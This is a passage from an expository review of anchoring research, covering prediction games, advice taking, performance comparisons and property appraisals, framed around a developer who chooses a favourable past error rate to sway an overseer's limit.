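The largest collection of evidence is Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. It reports an average effect (Hedges' g) of 0.825, which means that two groups' average estimates differ by 0.825 times the typical spread of estimates within a group. If one group sees a high number, another sees a low one, and estimates in both are normally distributed, an effect of this size means that a random member of the high group will give a higher estimate than a random member of the low group about 72 percent of the time. If the numbers had no effect, this would be 50 percent.

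The same effect size can correspond to very different weights. If overseers' estimates typically differ by 1.15 percentage points, an effect of 0.825 is a gap of about 0.95 points. That would be a weight of 47 percent if the two numbers were 2 points apart, but under 10 percent if they were 10 points apart. We therefore can't use the average effect size to predict how far the developer's 7 percent will move a limit, or to judge whether that movement is too large.

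The confidence interval for the average is narrow, from 0.765 to 0.884, and the average remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the individual effects vary a great deal. About 94 percent of the variation in measured effects reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (I² = 93.73 percent), so the average is a poor prediction for any particular setting. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, found only a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested.

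Some of the variation suggests why anchoring occurs. Random numbers had weak or no effects, which fits the idea that people infer something from a number that looks meaningful. Schley and Weingarten also found weaker effects when the number came from a different dimension, such as a height before an estimate of width, which fits selective recall. Payment and information about which way to adjust also affected the results, as expected if people adjust too little. Several mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

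The finding on payment is shaky, however. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a preregistered study with 1,968 participants. The study confirmed several of the patterns, including smaller effects among people who knew more about the subject, but payment made no difference. Experiments that pay for accuracy may differ from others in ways that a meta-analysis can't separate from the effect of payment.

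Numbers that people notice in passing also have little or no effect. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) argued in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that an uninformative number could influence people who never compared it with the quantity they were estimating, if they paid enough attention to it. The evidence that numbers influence people just by being in view has since largely collapsed, as Replication Index describes in *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021). A past error rate in an appendix is therefore probably less dangerous than one the developer asks the overseer to compare with a proposed limit.

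### Why uncertain people move further

People can show a larger anchoring effect without having a stronger bias. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge separate the *anchoring effect*, the measured gap between estimates, from *anchoring bias*, the underlying pull toward the number, and from noise, the imprecision of people's judgments. People perceive larger quantities less precisely, so they find it harder to tell 500 dots from 510 than 10 from 20. A wider range of answers then seems plausible, and the same pull can move an estimate further.

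Lee and Morewedge tested this in 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, who judged quantities such as the number of dots in a pattern or the most they would pay for hotels and donuts. Anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity. They also compared relevant with irrelevant anchors and found that noise amplified an existing bias but did not produce anchoring effects by itself.

A developer would therefore gain most from choosing the comparator when the overseer is least sure of the answer, as with a new kind of system. Some of the extra shift in the overseer's estimate would be justified, though, because an overseer who knows less should give the comparator more weight.

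### When comparison pushes a judgment away

A comparison is more likely to produce contrast when the comparator is very different from what people are judging. Strack and Mussweiler asked some students whether the mean winter temperature in the Antarctic was higher or lower than −20°C, and others whether it was higher or lower than −50°C. When the students then estimated the Antarctic temperature, their answers moved toward the number they had seen. When they estimated the temperature in Hawaii, students who had seen the warmer Antarctic figure gave lower estimates than those who had seen the colder one. A second pair of questions, about when Aristotle and Kant were born, showed the same pattern more weakly. However, each group had only eight students, and the camera and GPS result suggests that assimilation often persists when people switch to a different object.

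The format of the comparison also matters, and the evidence for this is much stronger. In Imhoff and Barker's dot experiments, people estimated the number of dots in a pattern of about 500, shown beside a second pattern with up to 400 dots more or fewer. A larger second pattern lowered their estimates when they could only see its dots, but raised them when its exact count was printed underneath. The printed counts were true, and the researchers varied them evenly in both directions instead of picking them to favor an answer. A careful judge could have used them to calibrate, for example by reasoning that a pattern half as dense as one with 900 dots has about 450. But the pattern being judged always had about 500 dots, so estimates that rose with the second pattern's count were mistaken.

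The same person can show assimilation and contrast at once. Imhoff and Barker use their protest example to show how scale distortion theory could explain this. The contrast effect is that 4,000 sounds tiny next to a counter-protest of 150,000. An officer who thinks the protest is medium-sized will therefore choose a larger figure to describe it, which moves the estimate toward 150,000. Similarly, a single distortion of the scale could both make the developer's new version look good and raise the limit.

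Extreme comparators may affect the two kinds of judgment differently. The pull of the printed counts stopped growing once the patterns differed by about 300 dots, as insufficient adjustment would predict, while the contrast from unlabelled patterns kept growing at a steady rate. In earlier work on faces, Barker and Imhoff found that ratings of traits such as trustworthiness moved toward a moderately different face but away from an extreme one. If error rates work similarly, a developer who could quote 20 percent instead of 7 might not get a much higher limit, but could make the new version look even better.

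## Experiments in which every number shown was accurate

The flight-time example comes from a mobile prediction game, Play the Future, which resembles the overseer's situation much more closely than experiments with random numbers do. Yasseri and Reher added 62 questions to the game in the summer of 2018. The 549 players made about 13,000 predictions, for points rather than money, and didn't know they were in an experiment. Every hint was a real figure for 50 of the questions, while the other 12 used forecasts the researchers had invented.

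### A prediction game with true hints

Everyone who opened a question saw the same first hint. Players could use a key to unlock a second one, and they never had more than three keys at a time. The researchers had randomly split the players into two groups, and the figure in the second hint was usually higher than the first for one group and lower for the other. An average of 219 players answered each standard question, about 58 of them after unlocking the second hint.

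For the flight from Toronto to Paris, the second hint was either 6:51 or 6:23, a gap of 28 minutes. To compare flights with share prices and temperatures, Yasseri and Reher divided this gap by the standard deviation of guesses among players who had seen only the first hint, and called the result the stimulus. The response is the gap between the two groups' median guesses, divided by the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 10 minutes, the flight question would have a stimulus of 2.8, and medians 17 minutes apart would give a response of 1.7.

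The anchoring index is the gap between the two groups' median guesses divided by the gap between their hints. Players were randomly assigned the hint they could unlock, so without that hint the two groups should have made similar guesses. The index therefore estimates how much weight players gave the second hint. It averaged 0.61, which for the flight would mean medians 17 minutes apart. The average was 0.49 when Jacowitz and Kahneman used numbers taken from other people's guesses. The 0.61 includes questions with invented forecasts, which influenced guesses more, so the average for true hints alone is probably a little lower.

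Yasseri and Reher also tested each question separately. The two groups' predictions differed significantly on every question except one, where the result was borderline.

### How much of the movement was justified

Yasseri and Reher describe the players' reliance on the hints as irrational, but they did not calculate how far a careful player should have moved. For a rough calculation for the flight, suppose the ten-day period had ten flights with normally distributed times. The longest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the shortest is equally far below it, so a range of 28 minutes suggests a standard deviation of about 9 minutes. A player who knew this could subtract 14 minutes from the longest time or add 14 to the shortest and would get 6 hours 37 minutes either way, so the correct gap between the groups would be zero.

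Most players presumably didn't know how much flight times vary. For them, a longest time of 6:51 was weak evidence that the flight tends to run long. A gap of a few minutes between the groups would therefore have been reasonable, but 17 minutes looks like too much.

The questions about financial markets provide clearer evidence of error. Ten of them asked for a future share price or exchange rate, and the second hint was the highest or lowest value on a single past day. Players predicting Tesla's share price for the following Tuesday all saw that it had been $334.34 at the same time the previous Tuesday. The second hint was either that day's high of $343.55 or its low of $326.00. Neither figure helps predict whether the price will rise or fall over the next week, so players should have given it almost no weight, but the two groups' predictions still differed.

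On other questions, the second hint justified a large change in players' guesses. One question asked for the temperature in Amsterdam at noon on Saturday. The first hint was that it had been 61°F a week earlier, and the second was either Saturday's forecast high, 81°F, or its forecast low, 56°F. Someone who learns that the forecast high is 81°F should raise their guess a great deal (the answer was 73°F). The average of 0.61 combines questions like this with the share-price questions, so it doesn't measure how much players overweighted true numbers in general.

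Two questions about the football World Cup most resemble the developer's choice among five past versions. One asked how many passes there would be in Brazil's match against Belgium. The first hint was the 850 passes in Croatia's match against Nigeria. The second was either the 627 in Iran against Morocco or the 1,012 in Saudi Arabia against Egypt. All three figures were true and came from the same tournament. The researchers had picked one match with fewer passes than the first hint and one with more, and unlike "longest flight", nothing in the labels showed that a figure was unusual. The main difference from the developer's case is that nobody stood to gain from the participants' answers.

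Players also chose whether to unlock the second hint, but they didn't know which version they would get, so this choice doesn't undermine the comparison between the two groups. However, people who spend a key may be less sure of their own guess, or may value a hint more because they gave something up for it. People who receive a number they didn't ask for could give it less weight.

Experience made little visible difference. Among players who had seen a second hint, frequent players were about as far from the uninfluenced median as occasional ones. Those with a better record before the experiment did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, players generally did not follow the first hint on the eight questions where it was true but useless. For example, one question asked how many votes a post on an online forum would get, and the hint was that the forum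 had 101,000 subscribers.

### Extreme hints and invented forecasts

The response grew with the stimulus, but more and more slowly. When the hints were very far apart, players' guesses also became more scattered, because some followed the hint and others moved back toward less extreme values. Yasseri and Reher therefore calculated a second measure, the gap between the medians divided by the spread within the two groups that saw the second hint. This measure peaked when the hints were between two and five standard deviations apart. It then fell because players disagreed more about how seriously to take the hint, not because the medians came closer together.

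The levelling-off may partly reflect good judgment. Yasseri and Reher did not vary how extreme the hints were within a question, so large and small stimuli always came from different questions. A stimulus can be large because the hints are far apart, or because players already agree closely without the second hint. Players who agree because they know the subject well should give the hint less weight.

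Yasseri and Reher suggest, subject to further testing, that a seller might do best with a price two to five standard deviations above what people would typically suggest. That seems to misapply their own measure of the stimulus, which is the distance between a high hint and a low one. Each hint lies only about half that distance from the middle, so on their evidence the range for a single number would be closer to one to two and a half standard deviations.

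The invented forecasts shifted players' guesses more than the true figures did. On a question about the share price of the auction house Sotheby's, the second hint was a prediction of either $60.31 or $57.81 from "Sally", a fictitious member of the game's team. The price turned out to be $55.84. Across the 12 questions with invented forecasts, the groups' median guesses were further apart than on questions with true hints of similar size, and guesses within each group were usually less scattered.

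A forecast answers the question directly, while players have to interpret the longest recent flight time. Giving more weight to a forecast from someone who works for the game is sensible if the forecast is real, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that players trusted authority more than facts. The true and invented hints also came with different questions and numbers, and Yasseri and Reher recommend testing the same number under different labels.

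### People usually give advice too little weight

Research on advice appears to show the opposite error. In the standard experiment, people make an estimate, see someone else's and then revise their own. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. A student who thought the Suez Canal opened in 1905 might learn that another student had said 1830.

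The advice consisted of real estimates from earlier students, which a computer drew at random. It was relevant and nobody had selected it to persuade, but it was often wrong. On average, the students gave it a weight of 0.27. Yaniv used the true dates to work out the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44. The advisers' average error was 49.6 years, compared with 56.1 for the students receiving the advice, so the general formula suggests a correct weight of about 0.56 if the errors were unbiased and independent.

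Underweighting the advice made these students only slightly less accurate. The advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only a few percent more. A wrong weight can increase error much more when someone has selected the advice.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The risk of losing a good reputation might restrain a developer who expects to deal with the same overseer for years, but the overseer would first have to discover the four missing rates.

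Yaniv thinks people underweight advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for the rest), as they should. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, instead argues that people bring habits to the laboratory from a world in which trusting the wrong adviser can be very harmful. Discounting advice could be sensible there even though it loses money in an experiment with honest advisers. If so, people may be applying a rough selection discount to everyone. But a developer with five rates to choose from deserves a larger discount than a random student, and the urn experiment suggests that people increase their discount too little as selection gets worse.

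The advice experiments also provide better evidence about extreme numbers. In another of Yaniv's studies, a computer generated advice by moving each student's estimate up or down by a random number of years. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave a weight of 0.31 to advice about 18 years from their own estimate, which means they moved roughly 5 years toward it. The weight fell to 0.28 at about 43 years and 0.23 at about 72 years, which correspond to moves of roughly 12 and 17 years. More extreme advice still moved these students further, but each additional year of distance had less effect. The weights suggest that a developer gains from quoting a worse past rate, with diminishing returns.

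*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes a person's best guess from the range of values the person considers possible. People often revise their best guess too little in response to advice, yet the advice can make them more overconfident. An overseer who moves only slightly toward 7 percent might still become too sure of the result.

### How both findings can be true

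Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, finds it odd that anchoring researchers treat any movement toward a number as a bias, while advice researchers complain that people don't move far enough.

Much of the conflict comes from the different standards used to judge people's behavior. People in advice experiments typically move about 30 percent of the way toward the advice, according to Schweickart, though later experiments have tended to find somewhat more. If people gave every number a weight of about 0.3, whatever its source, they would give too little weight to an adviser who knows as much as they do and too much to a wheel of fortune. They are more discerning than that, as the useless hints in the prediction game show, but similar behavior can still count as underreaction in one experiment and overreaction in another.

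The average can also hide differences between individuals. Schweickart notes that people reject advice completely in about 30 to 40 percent of cases, while others adopt it outright or settle somewhere in between. An individual overseer is therefore unlikely to move the average 30 percent of the way toward the developer's figure. One may ignore the figure, and another may accept it as the new starting point.

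Timing matters too, because people in advice experiments write down an estimate before they see the number, and most people in anchoring experiments do not. Schweickart tested part of this difference by asking people to estimate countries' populations and then revise their estimates after seeing new figures. They were more likely to reject a new figure when they could see their earlier estimate.

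*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies that directly tested whether it matters if people see advice before or after making their own estimate. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and earned a bonus if they came within three years. Half saw what they were told was another person's guess before they saw the photograph, and half made their own guess first. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually good. People who saw it first tended to treat it as a starting point and adjust away from it, and fewer of them ended up close to it than of those who guessed first.

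A larger experiment with 1,232 people also included bad advice. The researchers took the highest or lowest guesses from another group, so a photograph of a 40-year-old man might come with a suggested age of 20 or 60. These were real guesses chosen because they were extreme, much as the developer chose the 7 percent. People who saw this advice before the photograph kept their guesses too close to it, which made them less accurate. People who had already made a guess were less affected. Even so, both groups did better overall than people who received no advice.

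The same person can therefore give too little weight to advice that arrives after they have settled on an answer, but too much weight to an extreme number they see first. Most players in the prediction game saw the hints before settling on an answer, so their situation was closer to that of the anchoring experiments. The same is true of an overseer who opens the developer's report before thinking about what error rate to tolerate.

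An overseer might ask an outside expert for an estimate to reduce the influence of the developer's figure, but mentioning that figure in the question would reduce the benefit. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who include a number when they ask for advice gain less from averaging the adviser's estimate with their own, because the number gives both estimates a shared source of error.

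### Performance compared with the past or with others

In the experiments described so far, people had to produce a number that researchers could check. Overseers also have to decide whether a number is good enough, which may be impossible without a comparison. Few people can say, for example, whether a school with a 77 percent pass rate is good. *Making sense of performance information on effectiveness, costs, and equality* (2021) argues that people tend to disregard figures on effectiveness and cost when they have nothing to compare them with. Whoever supplies the comparison therefore has considerable influence over how people interpret the figure.

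Olsen (2017), in *Compared to What?*, tested two kinds of comparison in a representative survey of 3,443 Danish citizens. People evaluated performance data on education in one experiment and on unemployment in the other. Olsen assigned them comparisons with past results and with other organizations. Both affected the ratings, but the comparison with other organizations had almost twice as much influence. Some evidence also suggested that results worse than the comparison figure lowered ratings more than better results raised them.

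Professionals respond to comparisons as well. Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty (2020), in *How Historical and Social Comparisons Influence Interpretations of Performance Information*, asked 300 American managers to rate a school from its exam results. The managers had worked for 25 years on average, and half came from the public sector. The researchers based the pass rates, 77 percent in English and 79 percent in mathematics, on real data from Indiana. A control group saw only the results. Others also read how the school compared with its neighbors, or that its results had changed by two percentage points since the previous year.

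Managers who read that the school did poorly compared with its neighbors rated it significantly lower than the control group did, although the pass rate was the same. The comparison with the previous year had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence against an effect, because the two-point change, though realistic, was small and the sample was less than a tenth the size of the Danish one. A past rate of 7 percent next to a current rate of 3 percent is a much more striking contrast.

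In *Compared to whom?*, Rutherford, Rabovsky and Darnley ran the same experiment about American schools with students, members of the public and public managers. The three groups responded in largely similar ways, with some differences, so professional experience evidently doesn't make people immune to the choice of comparison.

These experiments do not show that anyone made a mistake. If neighboring schools did better with similar pupils, the school's 77 percent is less impressive, and a sensible manager should lower the rating. The comparisons were relevant within the scenarios, and the researchers, not the schools, decided which one each participant saw. The problem arises when the organization under review makes that choice. A school that has improved but still trails its neighbors will want to present its own past results, just as a company can choose which year's earnings to put next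 to its latest results.

The developer has the same choice. If competing systems wrongly reject only 1 percent of valid applications, the developer has a strong incentive to leave them out and compare its newest version only with its earlier ones. If overseers respond as the Danish citizens did, the omitted comparison with competitors would have influenced them more than the comparison with earlier versions.

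### Comparing a new risk with a familiar one

Companies with hazardous products have long used comparisons to make a risk seem acceptable. A plant manager might say that living near the plant is safer than driving to work. The figures may be correct, but driving is different because people choose to do it for their own benefit.

Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic advised managers of chemical plants on comparing risks in a 1988 manual, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*. They ranked types of comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The top category included comparisons of the same risk at two times and comparisons with a regulatory standard. Comparisons with unrelated risks, such as driving or smoking, ranked last.

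Emilie Roth, Granger Morgan and colleagues tested the ranking in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They asked four varied groups of people to judge the acceptability of 14 example statements from the manual. The judgments did not correlate with the manual's predictions. This counts against the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the comparisons affect how people feel about a risk, because people judged only how acceptable the statements were. Someone can find a comparison reasonable without tolerating any more risk because of it, and someone else might resent the comparison with driving but still come away less worried.

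The manual's advice also has a gap that matters more here, which is that it doesn't guard against selectively chosen comparators. The manual most recommends comparing the same risk at two times, and putting the newest version's 3 percent next to an earlier version's 7 percent does that. Readers can't tell from the type of comparison that the developer had five earlier versions to choose from.

### From estimates and ratings to limits

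None of these experiments asked people to set a limit. The players and the history students estimated facts, the citizens and managers rated performance, and Roth and colleagues' participants judged statements. Estimates moved toward the reference numbers (assimilation), while ratings moved away from them (contrast), so that a school looked worse beside better schools. To predict what happens to an oversight threshold, we have to combine these conflicting results.

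Assimilation would raise the overseer's limit. Contrast could raise it too, because an overseer judging whether a possible limit is strict enough will compare it with 7 percent, and 4 percent will look strict.

The size of the increase is much harder to predict. Players in the prediction game learned the right answer within days and earned points for coming close to it, which gave them some reason to resist a misleading hint. An overseer who sets a limit gets no such correction, but may have firm views about how much harm is tolerable that needn't depend on what earlier versions did. Neither the 0.61 from the game nor the 0.27 from the history questions is a reliable forecast of how far limits will move.

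A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show some people only the developer's 7 percent rate, some only the 1.5 percent rate, and some all five true rates, then ask everyone to set a limit. There is no correct limit to compare the answers with, but the group that saw all five rates would show what limits similar people set when nobody has filtered the evidence. The difference between that group's average limit and the average for the group that saw only the 7 percent rate would measure how much the developer gained by choosing that number.

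## Estate agents and property appraisers

Few of the people in these experiments were doing their usual work. Estate agents and appraisers value houses for a living, and researchers have studied how they respond to false prices planted by experimenters and to genuine prices in ordinary sales.

### Two houses in Tucson

Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment with altered listing prices used a house appraised at $74,900 as well as the $135,000 one. According to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, dozens of agents took part. Each had twenty minutes to look around one of the houses. They also received a packet describing the house, other homes for sale in the neighborhood and recent sales nearby, so they could have valued the house without its listing price. Northcraft and Neale set that price about 4 percent or 11 to 12 percent above or below the appraisal. Students did the same task.

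The agents estimated the appraised value, a suitable advertised price, a reasonable price to pay and the lowest offer they would accept as the seller. For the $135,000 house, the gap between average answers at the highest and lowest listing prices was 42 to 53 percent of the gap between those prices, depending on the question. This percentage is the anchoring index from the prediction game, calculated here from averages instead of medians. Kahneman later put the index at 41 percent for agents and 48 percent for students, according to A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012).

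The effect was very uneven, however. From the lowest listing price to the highest, the agents' average valuations were $114,204, $126,772, $125,041 and $128,754. Raising the listing price from $119,900 to $129,900 raised valuations by more than $12,500, but raising it another $20,000 added only about $2,000. Agents may have been more suspicious of high prices than low ones. They thought every listing price was too high, and they know that sellers tend to ask for too much. A low price is harder to dismiss because it could mean that the seller knows about a defect. But chance probably contributed too, because valuations rose by more than the listing price in the first step, which no theory of anchoring predicts.

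Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations. In Kahneman's account, the agents took pride in their ability to ignore it, while the students admitted that it had influenced them. Some agents may have been reluctant to say they had relied on someone else's price, but many probably didn't know they had. So asking overseers whether a developer's figure influenced them is unlikely to be much use.

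The altered listing prices misled the agents despite their professional experience and plenty of better evidence. This result does not establish how much weight a genuine listing price deserves. A seller wants a high price but also knows the house well and has to avoid scaring buyers away, so an agent may be right to give a genuine listing price a weight of 40 percent.

### Does experience help?

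Later experiments with property professionals have found effects of a similar size or larger. Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67 percent for estate agents and 86 percent for undergraduates. The researchers varied the price, so this experiment doesn't show the effect of a genuine price either.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the list price influenced the agents unconsciously, while the students used it deliberately because they had no idea what the property was worth. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. But if the students had no other basis for an estimate, the greater weight they gave the list price was more reasonable than the smaller weight the agents gave it.

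The most recent test, *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions* by Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), was done in Poland. Five experts first valued an apartment from a short description, at an average of 217,000 złoty. The researchers then gave the same description to 170 property professionals, adding a "proposed property price" of either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. The researchers had invented both prices, which were six standard deviations from the experts' average. The professionals' valuations averaged 195,882 złoty with the lower price and 267,508 złoty with the higher one, which gives an anchoring index of 46 percent.

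Kazak and colleagues conclude that experience made no difference, but their test could easily have missed a benefit. They checked whether experience was related to people's errors in estimating the value, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If experienced people were less influenced by both prices, they would overestimate less after the high price and underestimate less after the low one, and these changes could cancel out. Errors did vary more widely among people with up to five years' experience. The description also left out the apartment's location, which removed much of a local professional's usual advantage.

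Other evidence suggests that expertise can reduce anchoring. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments in which participants who received training anchored less than novices on a visual estimation task. Training on the exact task may help more than years in a profession, where feedback is often slow and incomplete. For example, an agent learns what a house sold for, but not what it would have sold for with a different listing price.

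Experts can also rely on an asking price because other pricing information takes more work to use. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that people familiar with property often gave too little weight to pricing information that was difficult to process, and based their expectations on the asking price. An overseer given a single past error rate on the first page and a long technical appendix faces the same temptation to rely on the easier number.

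### When experts distrust an exact price

Earlier studies had generally found that exact prices influence people more than round ones, but most of their participants were amateurs. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) showed a house listing to 223 German estate agents, who had 17 years of experience on average, and 230 amateurs. The listed price was either €980,000 or a more exact figure close to it, such as €978,781.63. The more exact the price was, the more amateurs were willing to pay. Agents were also willing to pay more when the price was moderately exact than when it was round, but not when it was extremely exact.

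In another experiment, 150 agents imagined buying a chemical plant worth between €17 million and €25 million. When the seller asked for €26,000,000, they were willing to pay €19.6 million on average. The average was higher, almost €22 million, when the seller asked for slightly less, €25,750,000. It was only €19.9 million when the asking price was €25,748,637. All these prices were invented, and an asking price is a request rather than a factual claim.

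The agents seem to have been judging the seller. They thought a seller who named a moderately exact price was competent, but took extreme exactness as a sign that the seller didn't know how to negotiate. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* supports this explanation. In that preregistered 2019 experiment, 400 estate agents negotiated over either a house or a motor yacht. Extremely exact prices backfired in both cases, although agents have no special knowledge of yachts.

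A short explanation can remove the experts' distrust. Loschelder and colleagues asked car salespeople how much they would pay for a used Peugeot. Their average answer was €23,931 when the asking price was moderately exact and €20,929 when it included cents. When the seller explained that the price with cents came from an expert's appraisal, adjusted for inspections, a scratch and long-distance use, the average was €23,350.

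This is a poor defense against a strategically chosen comparison figure. A measured error rate such as 7.04 percent is exact because it comes from a count, so its decimals are no reason for suspicion. The developer can also sound competent by explaining its counting method in detail, without revealing the four lower rates.

### The same house, appraised twice

Sales records provide evidence of how appraisers respond to a genuine number. American mortgage lenders usually need an appraisal before they lend, because the house is their security if the borrower stops paying. The appraiser is supposed to give an independent opinion of its market value, but receives the contract, which states the price the buyer and seller have agreed. This price is true and highly relevant, since a real buyer's willingness to pay is good evidence of what a house is worth. The buyer and seller both want the appraiser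 to confirm it, although nobody picked it from a list of other true prices.

Appraisers rarely value a house below its contract price. In 1993, 65 percent of appraisals were above the purchase price and another 30 percent matched it exactly. These figures do not prove bias, because most buyers may have paid a fair price. To test for bias, researchers needed a valuation of the same house by someone who did not know the contract price.

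Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, found 8,533 houses that had been appraised both before and after a buyer agreed a price. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, had taken ownership of the houses after the borrowers defaulted. It hired a local appraiser to value each house before putting it on the market. Once a buyer had agreed a price, the buyer's lender obtained a second appraisal from someone who knew that price. The two appraisals took place between 2012 and 2015, on average 82 days apart and always within six months, and nobody repaired or altered the houses in between. The sample includes houses whose sales later fell through, so it retains low second appraisals that may have ended a sale.

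The second appraisals, made by appraisers who knew the contract price, were 5.7 percent higher on average, or 4.2 percent higher after correcting for changes in local house prices. In the published version, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2020) report a gap of 4.2 to 8.3 percent. About 45 percent of appraisers who didn't know the contract price valued the house at or above it, compared with 93 percent of those who did. The valuation matched the contract price exactly in 3 percent of the first appraisals and 19 percent of the second.

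The first appraisals averaged 1 percent below the eventual contract price, and the second averaged 4 percent above it. The appraisers who knew less were therefore closer on average, though their individual valuations were more scattered.

This wasn't an experiment, and the two appraisers differed in purpose as well as in what they knew. One was helping an owner decide how to market a house, and the other was working on a loan application, which could explain some of the gap. The houses were also cheaper than most, and all had been through foreclosure. But among 3.75 million appraisals for home purchases in general, 92 percent were at or above the contract price, almost the same share as for the foreclosed houses.

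### How true sales can support a known price

An appraiser has to justify a value using recent sales of similar houses, rather than simply write down the contract price. The appraiser chooses the sales, adjusts their prices for differences such as an extra bathroom, and decides how much weight to give each one. Eriksen and colleagues could follow each of these steps. The table gives the share of houses for which the result was at or above the contract price at each step.

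| Stage of the appraisal | Contract price unknown | Contract price known |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the chosen sales | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | 54% | 82% |
| Final valuation | 45% | 93% |

Foreclosed houses tend to be among the cheapest in their neighborhoods, so appraisers often compare them with better houses that have sold. They should then adjust the average price of those sales downward. Appraisers who did not know the contract price lowered the average by about $7,400, while those who knew it used fewer sales (3.8 on average instead of 6.4) and lowered the average by only about $2,400. This difference in adjustments accounts for about four fifths of the dollar gap between the two final valuations.

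The weighting changed the average valuation only slightly, but it often determined whether a valuation reached the contract price. Appraisers who knew that price almost always gave extra weight to the expensive sales when the adjusted sales averaged just below it, but rarely did when the average was already above it. Appraisers who didn't know the price showed no such jump in weighting.

Two small decisions can raise a valuation to the contract price, as an invented example shows. The contract price is $200,000, and six similar houses have sold nearby. Their adjusted prices are $180,000, $186,000, $190,000, $196,000, $204,000 and $208,000, which average $194,000. An appraiser who leaves out the two cheapest because they are slightly less similar gets an average of $199,500. If the appraiser then gives the $204,000 sale a weight of 40 percent and the other three 20 percent each, the valuation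 rises to $200,400.

Every sale in this calculation is real, and the appraiser can defend each decision because good practice favors the most similar houses. The developer in the running example chooses one past rate to influence an overseer, whereas here the appraiser receives the number and chooses comparable sales that justify it. An overseer who hears that a developer hopes for a 4 percent limit could likewise choose past cases that justify that limit.

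Appraisers also use judgment when describing a house. On six-point scales, the two appraisers agreed about a house's condition only 56 percent of the time and about the quality of its construction 60 percent of the time. The second appraiser gave slightly better ratings on average, although many disagreements went in each direction. Allowing for differences in how the appraisers described the house reduces the 4.2 percent gap to 3.1 percent. But this adjustment may remove part of the bias itself if knowing the contract price led appraisers to describe the house more favorably.

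Mayer and Nothaft's *Appraisal overvaluation* (2022) also found bias in appraisals from 2015 and 2016. The houses that appraisers used for comparison were generally worth more than the house they were valuing, which makes the adjustments for differences between the houses especially important.

Recorded sale prices aren't always accurate. Researchers compared the prices agents reported to a local listing service with the closing documents and found a discrepancy in nearly one case in eleven, according to the Miami Herald's *Are some realty agents hyping their numbers?* Overstatements outnumbered understatements by almost three to one. Most of the prices were correct, though, and false records aren't needed to explain how appraisers reach the contract price.

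### Anchoring or incentives?

Anchoring alone doesn't explain this pattern. Suppose the appraisers who knew the contract price had given it a weight of 50 percent in their valuations. A valuation that would otherwise have been 10 percent above or below the contract price would then have been 5 percent above or below it. The share of valuations below the contract price would have stayed at about 55 percent, but it was only 7 percent. Rising house prices between the two appraisals could explain only a small part of this drop.

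An appraiser might instead start at the contract price and stop there because it seems plausible, as the theory of insufficient adjustment suggests. That could explain many of the exact matches, but not why about 73 percent of the second appraisals were above the contract price, compared with about 42 percent of the first.

Incentives explain much better why so few appraisals fall below the contract price. Lenders base the loan on the contract price or the appraised value, whichever is lower, so a valuation above the contract price causes no trouble. A valuation below it may lead to a bigger down payment, a renegotiation or a collapsed sale. Before 2009, lenders could choose their appraisers directly, and there was evidence that some stopped giving work to appraisers whose valuations were low. Reforms then restricted this pressure. The share of appraisals at or above the purchase price fell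 from more than 98 percent just before the housing crash to about 94 percent in 2009, but had risen back to 96 percent by 2015.

Softer incentives remained after the reforms. Loan officers and estate agents may still ask an appraiser to consider additional sales, which can mean unpaid work. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues tested whether these relationships matter in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, using 6.5 million appraisals and the 25.3 million sales they were based on. When weighting the sales equally would have given a valuation below the contract price, appraisers used unequal weights to reach that price more than 69 percent of the time. A given appraiser was most likely to do this for the lenders, loan officers and brokers they worked with most often.

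The appraisers knew the contract price in all of these cases, so knowing it can't by itself explain why they treated familiar contacts differently. Any useful information a familiar broker provided about a house should mainly affect which sales appraisers chose and how they adjusted them, but Eriksen and colleagues found the effect in the weights appraisers applied afterwards. Intermediaries called appraisal management companies partly reduced the bias, which also suggests that relationships contribute to it.

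Other studies also point to incentives. Calem, Kenney and colleagues (2021), in *Appraising home purchase appraisals*, explain the shortage of low valuations with a model of what appraisers stand to gain or lose. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, in *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, used data from 3.5 million loan applications to compare appraisers' descriptions of the same properties. For 98 percent of properties, the descriptions differed on at least one of seven attributes, and the errors fitted a pattern of misreporting that inflated valuations.

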